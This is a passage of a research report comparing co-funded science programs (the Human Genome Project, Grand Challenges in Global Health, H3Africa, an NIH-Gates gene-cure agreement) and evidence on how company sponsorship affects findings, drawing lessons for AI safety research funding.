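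Attendees adopted the proposal by a show of hands, voting as individuals. Francis Collins, who led NIH's genome program, wrote "endorsed unanimously" in one part of his notes and "I think we agreed" in another. Few of them had the authority to bind their funders, so the agreement had little force until the funders wrote it into their grants.

Wellcome did so within months. NIH added a similar condition in April 1996, but the US Bayh-Dole Act lets universities patent inventions they make with federal money, so NIH could only call raw sequence "inappropriate" for patents and warn that it would monitor its grant-holders' patent filings. Germany, France and Japan had to make exceptions to their own policies. China joined in 1999, on condition that its funders accepted daily release.

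Even then, compliance was uneven, and in 1997 some centres were still releasing data only once a quarter. The partners had more success with a public index in which each centre declared the regions it planned to sequence. From that year, a centre could claim only about three times as much DNA as it had released the year before, so one that withheld data or promised too much lost the right to reserve regions. The pressure to release was "punishment by public humiliation", according to Elbert Branscomb, who directed the Energy Department's genome institute.

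The project published a draft sequence in 2001 and finished in 2003, two years before its original deadline. It is the best evidence that a government agency and a charity can run one program without merging their money. But the partners had the unusual advantages of all wanting the same product and being able to count how much of it each centre had delivered. NIH and Wellcome were also so dominant that a reluctant partner had little choice but to cooperate. Michael Morgan, who organised the Bermuda meeting for Wellcome, recalled that the big centres "would just roll over" anyone who refused. AI safety has no agreed end product, and no pair of funders with that much power over the others.

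### Grand Challenges in Global Health

Bill Gates announced Grand Challenges in Global Health in January 2003. His foundation had proposed the program, which it modeled on the list of unsolved problems that the mathematician David Hilbert presented in 1900. The Gates Foundation gave $200 million to the Foundation for the NIH, which issued the call for proposals and managed the awards.

Before calling for proposals, the partners asked scientists which problems the program should tackle. *Grand Challenges in Global Health* (Varmus, Klausner and colleagues, 2003) reports that researchers in 75 countries sent in 1,048 ideas in less than three months. A scientific board of 20 people from 13 countries, chaired by the Nobel laureate Harold Varmus, sorted the ideas and agreed on 14 challenges at a two-day meeting in August. The challenges included developing vaccines that need no refrigeration, a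 staple crop with a full range of nutrients, and ways to stop mosquitoes spreading disease.

The board had limited independence from the funders. Two members worked for the Gates Foundation, three worked for NIH, and one came from the drug company GlaxoSmithKline. Varmus served on the three-person executive committee with Richard Klausner, who ran the Gates Foundation's global health program, and Elias Zerhouni, the director of NIH.

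The board's power also seems to have shrunk over time. In his letter inviting scientists to join the board of Grand Challenges in Global Health, Varmus said they would make "the final funding decisions". By October 2003, he and his colleagues expected the board only to make recommendations to the Foundation for the NIH. According to the Gates Foundation's *Announcement to Awards*, seven panels with more than 150 experts assessed the proposals, and the executive committee and staff from the two foundations then recommended which should go forward. The full board may still have voted, though the Gates Foundation doesn't mention it. If it didn't, the final recommendations came from a group in which Varmus was the only person known not to work for a partner.

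About 1,500 teams sent letters of intent, 405 wrote full proposals and 43 received offers. Roughly nine in ten full proposals were unsuccessful, compared with about four in ten in the Alignment Project.

The grant offers went out in June 2005, about eight months later than the board had planned. By then Gates had added $250 million, saying that the program had more good proposals than it could fund. The Gates Foundation's *Grand Challenges in Global Health Initiative Selects 43 Groundbreaking Research Projects* (2005) puts the total for the 43 grants at $436.6 million, or about $10 million each. Wellcome added $27.1 million and the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, a government agency, added $4.5 million. The heads of both organisations were on the scientific board by the time the awards were announced.

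Gates therefore supplied about 93% of the money, which made the partnership mostly one donor's program. NIH was a founding partner but put no cash into the fund, according to the Gates Foundation's published list of contributions. Its role, under the foundation's *Fourteen Grand Challenges in Global Health Announced in $200 Million Initiative* (2003), was to find related work suitable for government money, perhaps by issuing its own calls alongside the main one.

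### The charge of technical fixes

Critics have argued that Grand Challenges steered health research towards gadgets and vaccines and away from poverty, clinics and clean water. *The New Grand Challenges Social Justice and Health Equity* (2015), from NCRP, a group that scrutinises American foundations, compared the program to venture capitalism and objected that each project sought a technological answer to a problem the Gates Foundation had picked.

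Whoever frames an open request for ideas has a lot of influence, even if other people choose among the answers. The board picked the 14 challenges from other people's suggestions, but the request had already defined a grand challenge as "a specific scientific or technological innovation" that would remove a barrier to better health. Someone who thought the main barrier was a shortage of nurses had nothing to submit. Varmus and colleagues also ruled out building laboratories and training researchers in poor countries, which they considered important but outside the program.

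The board knew that its list leaned heavily towards infectious disease. It explained that these diseases account for the widest health gaps between rich and poor countries, and that scientists understand their causes well enough to name the next obstacle. The first reason is good, but the second amounts to choosing problems because they suit the format. The board also planned workshops on chronic disease, water and food.

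By 2014 the Gates Foundation had spent $1 billion on Grand Challenges and its smaller successors, and none of the projects had yet made a significant contribution to saving lives. HeraldNet's *After 10 years, few payoffs from Bill Gates’ ‘Grand Challenges’*, a reprinted newspaper report on the program's anniversary meeting, says Gates called himself and his foundation "naive" four times. He had underestimated both the science and the difficulty of getting new technology to people without basic medical care. For example, some researchers had found promising ways to make vaccines that didn't need refrigeration, but Africa's whole vaccine distribution system already relied on refrigerators, so there was little point in selling the new vaccines.

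David McCoy, a public health expert at Queen Mary University of London, argued that the main harm was that the publicity around Grand Challenges drew the world's attention away from health systems' ability to reduce many diseases with existing treatments.

Gates replied that the foundation had always expected most of the projects to fail. It estimated that 20% of the original ones were on track to have a real effect, about what he said he had expected. He also pointed to the number of talented scientists who had moved into global health. That partly answers McCoy, because many of the grants went to teams with chemists, engineers and statisticians who had never worked in the field and were unlikely to have run rural clinics otherwise. It doesn't answer the point about attention, since governments and other donors may have followed Gates's example. Canada, Brazil, India and the US Agency for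 International Development (USAID) all started similar programs.

The 20% figure was the foundation's own estimate. At the same meeting, Varmus asked for a critical evaluation of the program he had helped lead. "Was the program actually a success?" he said. "We don't know." The Gates Foundation's ten-year retrospective, *Grand Challenges in Global Health*, written by a journalist and a scientific editor, describes 14 of the 44 original projects. One project used a bacterium that stops mosquitoes from passing on dengue, and was then in field trials with promising early results. Although a selection like this can illustrate how discoveries happen, we can't tell from it whether $450 million would have done more good elsewhere.

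In 2008 the foundation changed its approach and began making much smaller grants for a wider range of ideas. It later gave more of them to scientists in developing countries and to projects that didn't involve new technology. Grand Challenges Canada's *Grand Challenges Success and Surprise* also concluded that offering every applicant up to $20 million had been unwise. USAID designed its version of the program to produce results quickly. USAID estimated that a cheap antiseptic gel for newborns' umbilical cords had saved 5,000 lives in Nepal by 2014.

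### H3Africa

In 2010, NIH and Wellcome launched Human Heredity and Health in Africa (H3Africa) with the African Society of Human Genetics to build up genetic research on the continent. Scientists there had too few laboratories, and few studies had included African populations. A working group wrote a white paper on what African laboratories needed, and both funders used it to plan their programs.

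They then issued separate calls. NIH's *Human Heredity and Health in Africa (H3Africa)* (2016) lists what NIH funded in the first five years: research centres, individual projects, stores of biological samples and a computing network, each with its own budget. Wellcome supported collaborative research projects. The funders thus split the work as well as the cost, and NIH could pay for shared facilities that Wellcome's researchers would also need.

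The awards went directly to African institutions. Grant-holders and staff from both funders belonged to a single consortium, whose working groups wrote common policies. NIH expected new applicants to adopt these policies or explain why they couldn't. This arrangement was looser than a joint contract but probably more durable, because the researchers who had to follow the rules had helped write them.

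The sums changed a good deal over time. NHGRI's *Applicants Wanted* (2011), from the NIH institute that managed the program, put NIH's planned contribution at about $53 million over five years and Wellcome's at $12 million. NIH expected to spend more than $76 million in the second five years. H3Africa's *Funding* gives a total of about $180 million from all sources for 2011 to 2021.

Wellcome also handed over some of its control. NHGRI's *Genomics in Africa expands through the Human Heredity and Health in Africa* (2016) reports that Wellcome would start sending its money for African research through a new platform that the African Academy of Sciences had helped to found. NIH kept making its own awards. Because the two funders had never pooled their money, Wellcome could make this change without renegotiating the whole program.

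H3Africa's researchers published more than 700 papers from over 50 projects in 30 countries, according to *The Value Proposition of Coordinated Population Cohorts Across Africa*. *Building blocks for better biorepositories in Africa* reports that the consortium has stored over 80,000 high-quality DNA samples from people in ten countries. The consortium and Illumina, which makes genetic testing equipment, designed a chip to detect about 2.5 million genetic variants relevant to African populations.

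The program's weakness was its end date. NIH paid for it largely from a fund that supports programs for at most ten years, and in 2016 it told applicants to explain how they would keep going after 2021. Requiring a plan doesn't secure another funder to pay for it, however, and many couldn't continue. Some of the studies that followed large groups of people found new money, but many others will no longer collect data on their participants over time, which is the main reason to set up such a study. The sample stores have survived on a mixture of funding, and a committee now hosted by an African foundation still handles requests for data and samples.

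### The 2019 agreement on gene-based cures

In October 2019, the NIH and the Gates Foundation each promised $100 million over four years to develop gene-based cures for HIV and sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder. About three quarters of babies with sickle cell disease are born in sub-Saharan Africa. Existing gene therapies required doctors to remove a patient's cells, alter them in a laboratory and put them back, which few African hospitals could do. The partners wanted treatments that would work entirely inside the body, and hoped to start clinical trials in the United States and Africa within seven to ten years.

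Cohen (2019), in *NIH and Gates Foundation lay out ambitious plan to bring gene-based treatments*, called the collaboration unusual and noted that the region often struggles to provide even basic medicines. This sharpens McCoy's objection. This time the partners had an answer, because they had made cost and ease of use part of the goal from the start. A cure given once could also make fewer demands on a weak health system than HIV drugs that patients take for life. But this argument works only if the cure is cheap, and nobody had yet made such a cure.

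The agreement was limited. NIH (2019) described two tasks: choosing and testing possible cures with money from both partners, and planning how to take the best ones into later trials. The partners postponed funding for those trials until they had something to test. Both continued their own research on the same diseases. They left newborn screening in Africa out of the agreement, though the cures would depend on it. NIH's announcement mentioned no joint call for proposals, shared review panel or common data policy.

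The seven-year mark passed in October 2026, but the partners gave themselves until 2029, so it is too early to say they missed the target. The first four years are harder to judge because neither partner seems to have published an account of what the $200 million paid for. Even an insider would find it difficult to say how much of the money was additional, since the partners had separate budgets and so much related work fell outside the agreement.

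### After NIH changed its rules on foreign awards

On 1 May 2025, NIH stopped issuing grants that included a foreign subaward, the usual way for an American university to pass part of its grant to a partner abroad. NIH said it would instead give foreign partners separate awards linked to the main one. It cited national security, concerns in Congress and poor records of where the money went (NIH, 2025). Eos' *NIH Bans U.S. Scientists from Funding New International Partnerships* reports that NIH had issued about 3,700 foreign subawards in the previous year.

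NIH (2025) dates its new application structure to 12 September, more than four months after the old system stopped. GHTC, a coalition of global health organisations, objected that the freeze applied to projects that reviewers had already selected. Rutgers' *NIH Policy on Foreign Awards* told the university's researchers that NIH might move a foreign partner's work to the United States, or end a project that couldn't continue without that partner.

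None of the four partnerships ended because of this change. The Human Genome Project had finished long before, and the original Grand Challenges grants used no NIH money. H3Africa's main funding had also run out by 2023, and NIH had made its H3Africa awards directly to African institutions, which the new policy still allows. The 2019 agreement is more exposed because its later stages need trials in Africa, and an American team that wants to test a cure with a hospital in Uganda or South Africa can no longer simply pass on part of its grant.

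Using a permitted form of award doesn't guarantee funding, however. Spotlight and GroundUp's *U.S. Pulls Funding for South African Medical Research* found that NIH, besides banning subawards, was failing to issue routine renewals for clinical studies in South Africa. Joint programs are easier to rescue if each partner keeps its own funds, because one partner's government can't freeze the other's grants. But the other partner can seldom replace all the lost money. If NIH had withdrawn from H3Africa in its second phase, Wellcome's projects would have lost the computing network and sample stores that NIH paid for.

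### What AI programs have copied

In these programs, the funders mostly kept their money separate, relied on a shared scientific group to set priorities, and agreed on rules for releasing data. AI funders have copied the separate funding much more than the shared scientific group or the data rules.

| Arrangement | Health programs | AI safety programs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate awards from each funder | Human Genome Project; H3Africa | NSF and Amazon; Canadian projects in the Alignment Project |
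| Open request for research topics | Grand Challenges | None of the main programs |
| Named scientific board with a role in choosing grants | Grand Challenges | None; the Alignment Project names its advisers but not its selection board |
| Common rules on releasing results | Human Genome Project; H3Africa | NSF and Amazon |

Parallel awards are common in both fields, but AI funders have seldom divided the work as NIH and Wellcome did in Africa, where one paid for facilities that everyone could use. The closest case is the computing credits that Amazon Web Services gave the Alignment Project. A public funder could go further by paying for shared test environments or a common computing cluster, so that researchers wouldn't depend on a company for them.

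The Alignment Project's advisers help set its direction, much as Varmus's board did for Grand Challenges, but the UK AI Security Institute drew the research agenda largely from the work of its own teams and collaborators. Asking the whole field for ideas first would have taken a few months, but it might have turned up questions that neither the institute nor its collaborators had considered, provided the request defined alignment broadly enough to allow unfamiliar answers.

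Common rules for releasing results are the most useful practice AI funders have neglected. NSF and Amazon had some, but in the Alignment Project and the multi-agent call, the terms depend on which funder pays. Two teams in the same program could therefore find similar faults in similar models, and only one might be free to disclose them immediately.

Safety researchers can't release everything daily, because a working method for getting past a model's safeguards could help an attacker. Funders could still agree on a deadline for publishing code and results, with a short list of acceptable reasons for delay, and state both in the call for proposals. They wouldn't need identical legal powers. When they funded the sequencing of the human genome, Wellcome could require its grant-holders to release their data and NIH had to rely partly on persuasion to discourage patents, but researchers around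 the world still got the genome for free.

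## Does company money change what researchers find?

Unlike Wellcome and the NIH in their joint programs, a company that sells AI can lose customers or face new regulation because of a damaging study of its product. Its money could therefore affect what researchers conclude as well as which topics they study, even if no one cheats.

### How a sponsor's money can affect a result

A new safeguard will look more impressive compared with an unprotected model than with the best rival method. A sponsor that helps plan the study can suggest the more flattering comparison, perhaps in good faith.

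Other design choices affect the findings as much. A team that tries to trick a model 100 times will usually find fewer failures than one that tries 10,000 times. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from social media, where many experiments ask people to take a short break from a platform. If the harm builds up over years, a few weeks away are unlikely to undo it, so the experiment can wrongly suggest that the platform is harmless.

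Researchers also decide how strong the evidence must be before they report an effect. Bak-Coleman and colleagues noticed that Meta, Facebook's owner, accepted fairly weak statistical evidence in a study of benefits to users' well-being. When Meta worked with academics on the 2020 US election, the team used a stricter standard. The team found a 2.6% drop in votes for Donald Trump among people who left Facebook, but treated the drop as possibly due to chance. Under the looser standard, it would have counted as an effect. The stricter standard was good practice for a study with many outcomes, but a company gains if researchers use a looser standard for benefits than for harms.

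A company can also keep a bad result to itself. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook research on a measure that failed to reduce harm on the platform, though the company has presumably tried measures that failed. University researchers may hold back results without anyone asking them to. A professor who hopes to renew a grant, or to keep using an unreleased model, may drop an awkward experiment or soften the abstract.

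The least visible way for a company to influence research is to fund people who already tend to find what it likes. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this "industrial selection". Even if these researchers are honest and work without interference, the published record shifts in the company's favor because they have more money than their colleagues, publish more and win more promotions.

Keeping the sponsor out of project selection is a good defence against industrial selection but does little about other kinds of influence. Because NSF chose the projects, Amazon couldn't pick researchers whose methods suited it or turn away a team that wanted to test its products. But after the awards, teams could still ask Amazon's scientists for advice on design and analysis. NSF also needed a separate publication rule to stop the sponsor from withholding results, and it had one. No rule can do much about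 a professor's hopes for her next grant, though a second source of money would make her less dependent on the sponsor.

Some researchers disclose which steps a funder took part in. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, received money from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The bank reviewed the study's design but, according to the funding statement, did not influence the data collection, analysis or reporting. The study also examined some of the organisations that fund the MIT groups behind it. Knowing this, readers can check the design for questions that are too lenient towards companies.

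### The evidence from drug trials

Medical researchers have the best evidence on sponsorship because they can compare thousands of similar studies with and without company money. In 2017, Andreas Lundh and colleagues updated *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review published by Cochrane, a network that summarises medical evidence. They gathered 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. These papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

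Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked. If 50 out of 100 independent trials favoured a drug, we would expect about 64 out of 100 sponsored trials to favour it. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. Their conclusions matched their results less often than in other studies, so some of the bias was probably in the writing. Only four papers had usable data on harmful side effects, and the estimate was too uncertain to be informative.

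Sloppy methods don't explain why company-sponsored studies get different results from other studies. Lundh and colleagues found no difference in how the two kinds of study assigned patients to treatments or kept track of patients. Sponsored studies did better at blinding, which means hiding who is getting which treatment. The usual checklists for judging a trial would therefore miss the cause, which could be a weak comparison drug or unpublished trials with unfavorable results.

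In Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called this "definitive evidence" of bias. That seems a little strong. A company may pay mostly for trials of drugs it already expects to work, and those trials would succeed more often even if run perfectly. The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

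The estimate has at least been stable. An earlier version of the review, which covered 48 papers, had a ratio of 1.24 for favourable results, according to AAFP's *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes*. Cochrane's website still carried the 2017 version in August 2026.

Evidence from nearby fields is weaker. FoodNavigator-Asia's *Review of industry-sponsored nutrition studies* (2016) describes a comparison of 340 nutrition studies in which the difference between industry-sponsored studies and others could have been due to chance. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* covers reviews of artificially sweetened drinks and weight, and reports favourable results in three of the four reviews funded by the sweetener industry, compared with one of the 23 that had no industry sponsor or named no funder. This difference is large, but the industry-funded group included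 only four reviews.

One exception is *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, which analysed 49 animal studies of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. The studies without company money found larger benefits, although company-sponsored studies still tended to draw more favourable conclusions.

| Research | Outcome | Ratio, sponsored to other studies | 95% confidence interval | Source |
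|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and devices | Favourable results | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | Cochrane |
| Drugs and devices | Favourable conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | Cochrane |
| Nutrition | Favourable conclusions | 1.31 | 0.99 to 1.72 | FoodNavigator-Asia |
| Statins in animals | Favourable conclusions | 1.26 | 0.99 to 1.60 | *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins* |
| Reviews of sweetened drinks | Favourable results | 17.25 | 2.34 to 127.29 | *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* |

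The statin result makes sense if a company wants accurate answers from animal experiments before it pays for human trials. An AI company is in a similar position when it needs to know whether a safety method works before relying on it. Its interests are different when the research is about whether a product it already sells is dangerous.

### Why AI grants differ from drug trials

The drug figures probably overstate the effect of company money in a program like NSF's, because drug companies are usually much more involved in their trials. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* includes 409 company-sponsored trials, 329 of which had at least one author from industry. In the NSF programs, university researchers generally designed the work and wrote the papers.

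In the same data, results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the 303 trials funded only by companies, and in about 80% of the 106 that combined company money with other sources. This is the closest evidence from medicine on co-funding, and it suggests that adding other funders may reduce bias towards the sponsor. But the two groups of trials could have differed in other ways. For example, a charity might prefer to join trials of riskier treatments, which would fail more often whoever paid. Even 80% is high, perhaps because successful trials attract more citations.

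AI safety research also has no standard outcome like "the drug worked". A theorem about debate between AI systems favours no company in particular, but a test of how readily a chatbot helps with a cyber-attack clearly affects the chatbot's maker. If company money influences findings, the effect is probably much larger for the test than for the theorem.

### Company ties in AI research

Nobody seems to have measured whether company money, or co-funding in particular, changes the findings of AI safety research, though several groups have measured how common ties to companies are.

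Abdalla and Abdalla examined the funding of computer scientists in general, as well as AI ethics professors, at four universities. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could establish, 77 had received money directly from a large technology company. Among those who worked on AI, 48 of 83 (58%) had, the same percentage as among the ethics professors. Companies therefore don't seem to have singled out potential critics for funding. The data are about six years old, and the funding of another 118 professors was unknown.

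*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. As the field grew, the share that acknowledged company money rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with public or non-profit money and 2% of those with no declared funding. Citations measure attention, though, and company-funded papers may get more of it because their teams had more computing power. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) found that 28% of almost 59,000 papers on language processing had an author at a company.

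The most thorough recent study, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026), checked 295 social media papers in leading journals for recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, including jobs, funding and joint work with company employees. About half (49%) had such a tie, but only 20% disclosed one anywhere in the text. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. About a third of the papers with an academic editor had an editor with ties, and none of those papers disclosed the editor's ties.

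These researchers also found that company ties were more common in some topics than others, but they didn't test whether the ties changed the answer to a given question. Their definition of a tie is broad enough that a professor who wrote a paper with a Google employee three years ago could count as tied in a study of X.

Undisclosed ties to companies would distort any attempt to measure the effect of company money, because researchers would count some company-funded papers as independent. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared public funding records with editors' CVs and found that the records covered only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. AI research has similar gaps. Bosten and Kleinberg note that the main association for language-processing research doesn't require conflict-of-interest statements at its conferences. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*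 (2025), one proposal for evidence-based AI policy had 17 authors, five of whom had undisclosed ties to companies.

### A study that would answer the question

A pooled fund could test the effect of company money directly. After the panel had picked the winners, the host would draw lots to decide which teams got company money and which got public money. The lots are needed because companies and governments otherwise tend to fund different people and projects. All the grants would have the same size and terms, and each team would know who was paying. The experiment should include only projects that could produce bad news for the company, such as tests of its models.

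Teams would register their planned tests before starting. Raters who didn't know who funded the work would then judge how favourable each result was to the company and whether the abstract matched the result. They would also count the projects that published nothing, since a team that withholds a bad result leaves no paper to rate.

The main obstacle is the small number of projects. Suppose half the publicly funded projects reported favourable results, and company money multiplied that share by 1.27, the ratio from drug trials. The host would then need about 210 projects in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Alignment Project funded 60 projects in total, so a single round could reveal only a very large effect.

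A cheaper study could use papers that test several companies' models. If OpenAI-funded teams rated OpenAI's models as safer than Anthropic-funded teams did, and the reverse held for Anthropic's models, something connected with the funding would be affecting the results. That could still be industrial selection, because each company may fund teams that already think well of it. To handle this better, Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing the same authors' work before and after they join a company. Someone could do the same with professors who win their first company grant.

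### Dependence on access

For a safety researcher, access to a model can matter more than money. A company that provides access can decide which version of the model researchers test, how many questions they may ask it and which records they can see. These choices can affect a result even if the company never comments on a draft.

Social media researchers have already had this problem. In the data-sharing program Social Science One, they waited almost two years for data from Facebook. They had produced several papers before somebody discovered that the data left out nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025) found no sign that this was deliberate, but the researchers had no other data to check Facebook's against. In a later project, every experiment needed Meta's approval, which the independent observer called "independence by permission".

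The UK AI Security Institute's voluntary access to companies' models has also proved fragile. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until American agencies had finished their own reviews (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). The stated aim was to make sure US systems were secure first, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for testing.

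The White House then changed its mind, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), and the institute regained access after 17 days. Nobody reported that the interruption was related to the institute's findings. But it showed that a foreign government's decision can cut off a public body's access, even if that body is on excellent terms with the companies. A university team with a small grant would have even less bargaining power.

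Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute should avoid overstretching its technical staff, for example by becoming a research funder. If another body handled the grants, the program's host also wouldn't need favours from the companies whose models its researchers study. But the program would lose the institute's experts as advisers, who were one of the Alignment Project's main attractions.

Researchers can avoid some of this dependence by studying models that anyone can download, or products already on sale. But they then could not test a dangerous model before its release, when a warning would be most useful.

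### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund is co-funded but has no public host. It began in October 2023 with over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and four philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. At first, the companies had an outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, run the fund.

In its call for proposals, *AI Agent Verification and Evaluation* (December 2024), the AI Safety Fund described itself as "independent of its funders" and told applicants that critical views of those funders would not rule out a proposal. Applicants could read the grant agreement in advance and had to comply with a conflict-of-interest policy, whereas the Alignment Project published only one sentence on conflicts of interest.

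The AI Safety Fund gave its first-round grants only to researchers it had approached, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. It later held open competitions and chose eleven projects from over 100 proposals. In the call for proposals on AI agents, evaluators applied eight criteria, including how a team would get feedback from other researchers and how openly it would share its work.

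| | AI Safety Fund | NSF and Amazon | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Meridian Institute, then the Frontier Model Forum | NSF | UK AI Security Institute |
| Selection | Invited researchers at first, then open calls | NSF alone | Independent panel and selection board; funders could add their own scores |
| Publication | First-round results to be public | Prompt, after any patent filing | Terms vary by funder |
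| Code and inventions | Open-source licence preferred, with limits if release could cause harm | Permissive licence for code; free patent licence for both funders | Free licence to the project |

The fund did not remain as independent as promised. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum began managing the fund itself. Researchers had to apply to the call on AI agents by the end of January, while Meridian was in charge, but the Forum announced the winners in December. Some researchers who had applied to an independent body therefore received grants managed by an association of the companies they might criticise. The Forum credited "a rigorous review process" but did not say whether Meridian or its own staff chose the winners.

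The fund supported projects that could embarrass its funders. SecureBio, for example, received a grant to test whether AI agents will carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. The fund supported only research on models already in public use, so researchers needed little special help from the companies, but they couldn't use the grants to test unreleased models.

### Do readers trust company-funded research?

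Even if company money has no effect on a finding, it may affect whether people believe it. Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures*, tested this by giving doctors summaries of invented trials of invented drugs. They randomly varied the funding disclosures and the quality of the trials, through features such as sample size and blinding. The study had 269 participants, according to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012).

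The doctors recognised the better trials, but they trusted company-funded trials less, and were less willing to prescribe the drugs tested in them, whatever the quality of the trial. They had the most confidence in NIH-funded trials, according to NEJM Clinician.

The Cochrane reviewers found that the usual quality checks didn't explain why sponsored trials did better, so a doctor has some reason to be cautious even when a sponsored trial looks sound. It is harder to decide how cautious to be, and too much caution would lead doctors to ignore good treatments.

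Later experiments suggest that readers often don't trust a study any less when a company funded it. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* reports no evidence that these disclosures had a large effect on general practitioners' confidence. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a study of Dutch psychiatrists, found that disclosing company funding made no difference to how reliable they thought a trial was. Psychiatrists with more scientific experience were more sceptical of the trial, and those who received visits or money from drug companies were less sceptical.

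None of these experiments seems to have tested joint funding, in which a trusted funder is named beside a less trusted one. Readers might trust a paper funded by NSF and Amazon as much as one funded by NSF alone, or they might trust it less. Researchers could easily test this by showing officials the same AI safety paper with NSF, Amazon or both named as funders, which would cost far less than an experiment with 420 research grants.

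## Do separation rules hold when the sponsor has a stake in the result?

Individual cases are more useful than averages from thousands of drug trials for judging whether a particular rule will hold once a sponsor dislikes a result or a grant-holder. NIH has dealt with would-be sponsors from the alcohol, American football and opioid painkiller industries, all of which had a lot to lose. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from the US government and vehicle makers, has used a different design since 1980.

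### The trial of moderate drinking

NIH forbids its staff to solicit gifts. Its partnerships with companies should go through the Foundation for the NIH to keep donors from influencing a study's design or results, according to Scientific American's *Controversial Alcohol Study Cancelled by U.S. Health Agency*.

The Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health trial would have compared rates of heart disease and diabetes in people who had one drink a day and people who had none. Researchers planned to enrol 7,800 people at 16 sites. Five companies (Anheuser-Busch InBev, Carlsberg, Diageo, Heineken and Pernod Ricard) agreed to pay about $67 million of the $100 million cost. The National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism (NIAAA), the part of NIH in charge of the trial, expected to contribute $20 million over ten years, according to MDedge's *NIH cans study that relied on millions in funding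 from alcohol companies*.

The companies were involved long before the foundation was. In *Alcohol Industry Involvement in the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial*, Mitchell, Lesch and McCambridge (2020) analysed emails that NIH had made public and found that the trial's researchers first approached Diageo in 2013. An industry body then gathered comments from other producers. Executives asked whether breast cancer would count as an outcome, whether the trial would exclude women with a family history of it, and how the researchers would present any bad results. They also discussed placing trial sites in countries that mattered to a particular company.

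It is hard to tell which of these discussions changed the design, because the officials and researchers already expected the trial to show a benefit. In 2014, scientists told executives that the trial was "a unique opportunity to show that moderate alcohol consumption is safe" (Begley and Joseph, 2018, *Controversial NIH study of 'moderate drinking' will be terminated after scathing report*). The officials also thought the study was very unlikely to go ahead without the industry's money, so it would have been hard for them to refuse its requests.

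The resulting design favoured alcohol. The trial had too few patients and too short a follow-up to measure the effect on cancer, and its main outcome left out heart failure. NIH's later inquiry concluded that the trial "could show benefits while missing harms". Two NIH staff members had warned that it was too small. Peer reviewers had warned that the industry's input could bias it, but a senior NIAAA official told the researchers to ignore them.

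The competition for the grant was also unfair. According to NIH (2018), two or three scientists helped shape the call for proposals while NIAAA was writing it, and later led the trial. NIAAA never presented the call at an open meeting of its advisory council, where other researchers might have noticed the problem.

Some officials hid their dealings with the alcohol industry from colleagues. In February 2014, a wine industry blog reported that NIH was looking for company money for an alcohol trial. A senior NIAAA employee, whose division should have known about any such plan, asked about the report, and his superiors agreed not to answer him yet. The researchers' 2015 proposal to the foundation left out their meetings with the industry.

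The *New York Times* first raised concerns in July 2017. In March 2018 it published a fuller account, based on interviews with former officials and on emails and travel vouchers obtained under freedom-of-information law. Leaders at NIAAA and the foundation had also raised concerns internally, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *NIH halts trial funding following ‘significant process irregularities’* (2018). Francis Collins, then NIH director, ordered two reviews. One found that a small number of NIAAA employees had broken the policy on soliciting gifts, according to an NIH statement carried by DAIC (2018).

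NIH ended the trial in June 2018 after a unanimous vote by its advisory committee. By then the trial had enrolled 105 people and NIAAA had spent $4 million. The researchers defended the scientific integrity of their decisions, and their hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess, promised to review the findings.

NIH's reviewers found no problems in the agency's formal agreement with the foundation for the trial. The separation rule failed because the officials who should have kept the companies at a distance wanted the trial as much as the companies did. Most separation rules restrict only the sponsor, so they offer little protection when the host's own staff seek the sponsor's money.

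### The football league's gift

In September 2012, the National Football League (NFL) pledged $30 million through the same foundation for research on athletes' medical problems, which the league called the largest gift in its history. Researchers have found chronic traumatic encephalopathy (CTE), a brain disease linked to repeated blows to the head, in dozens of dead players. In 2013 the league settled for nearly $1 billion with former players who had sued over concussions.

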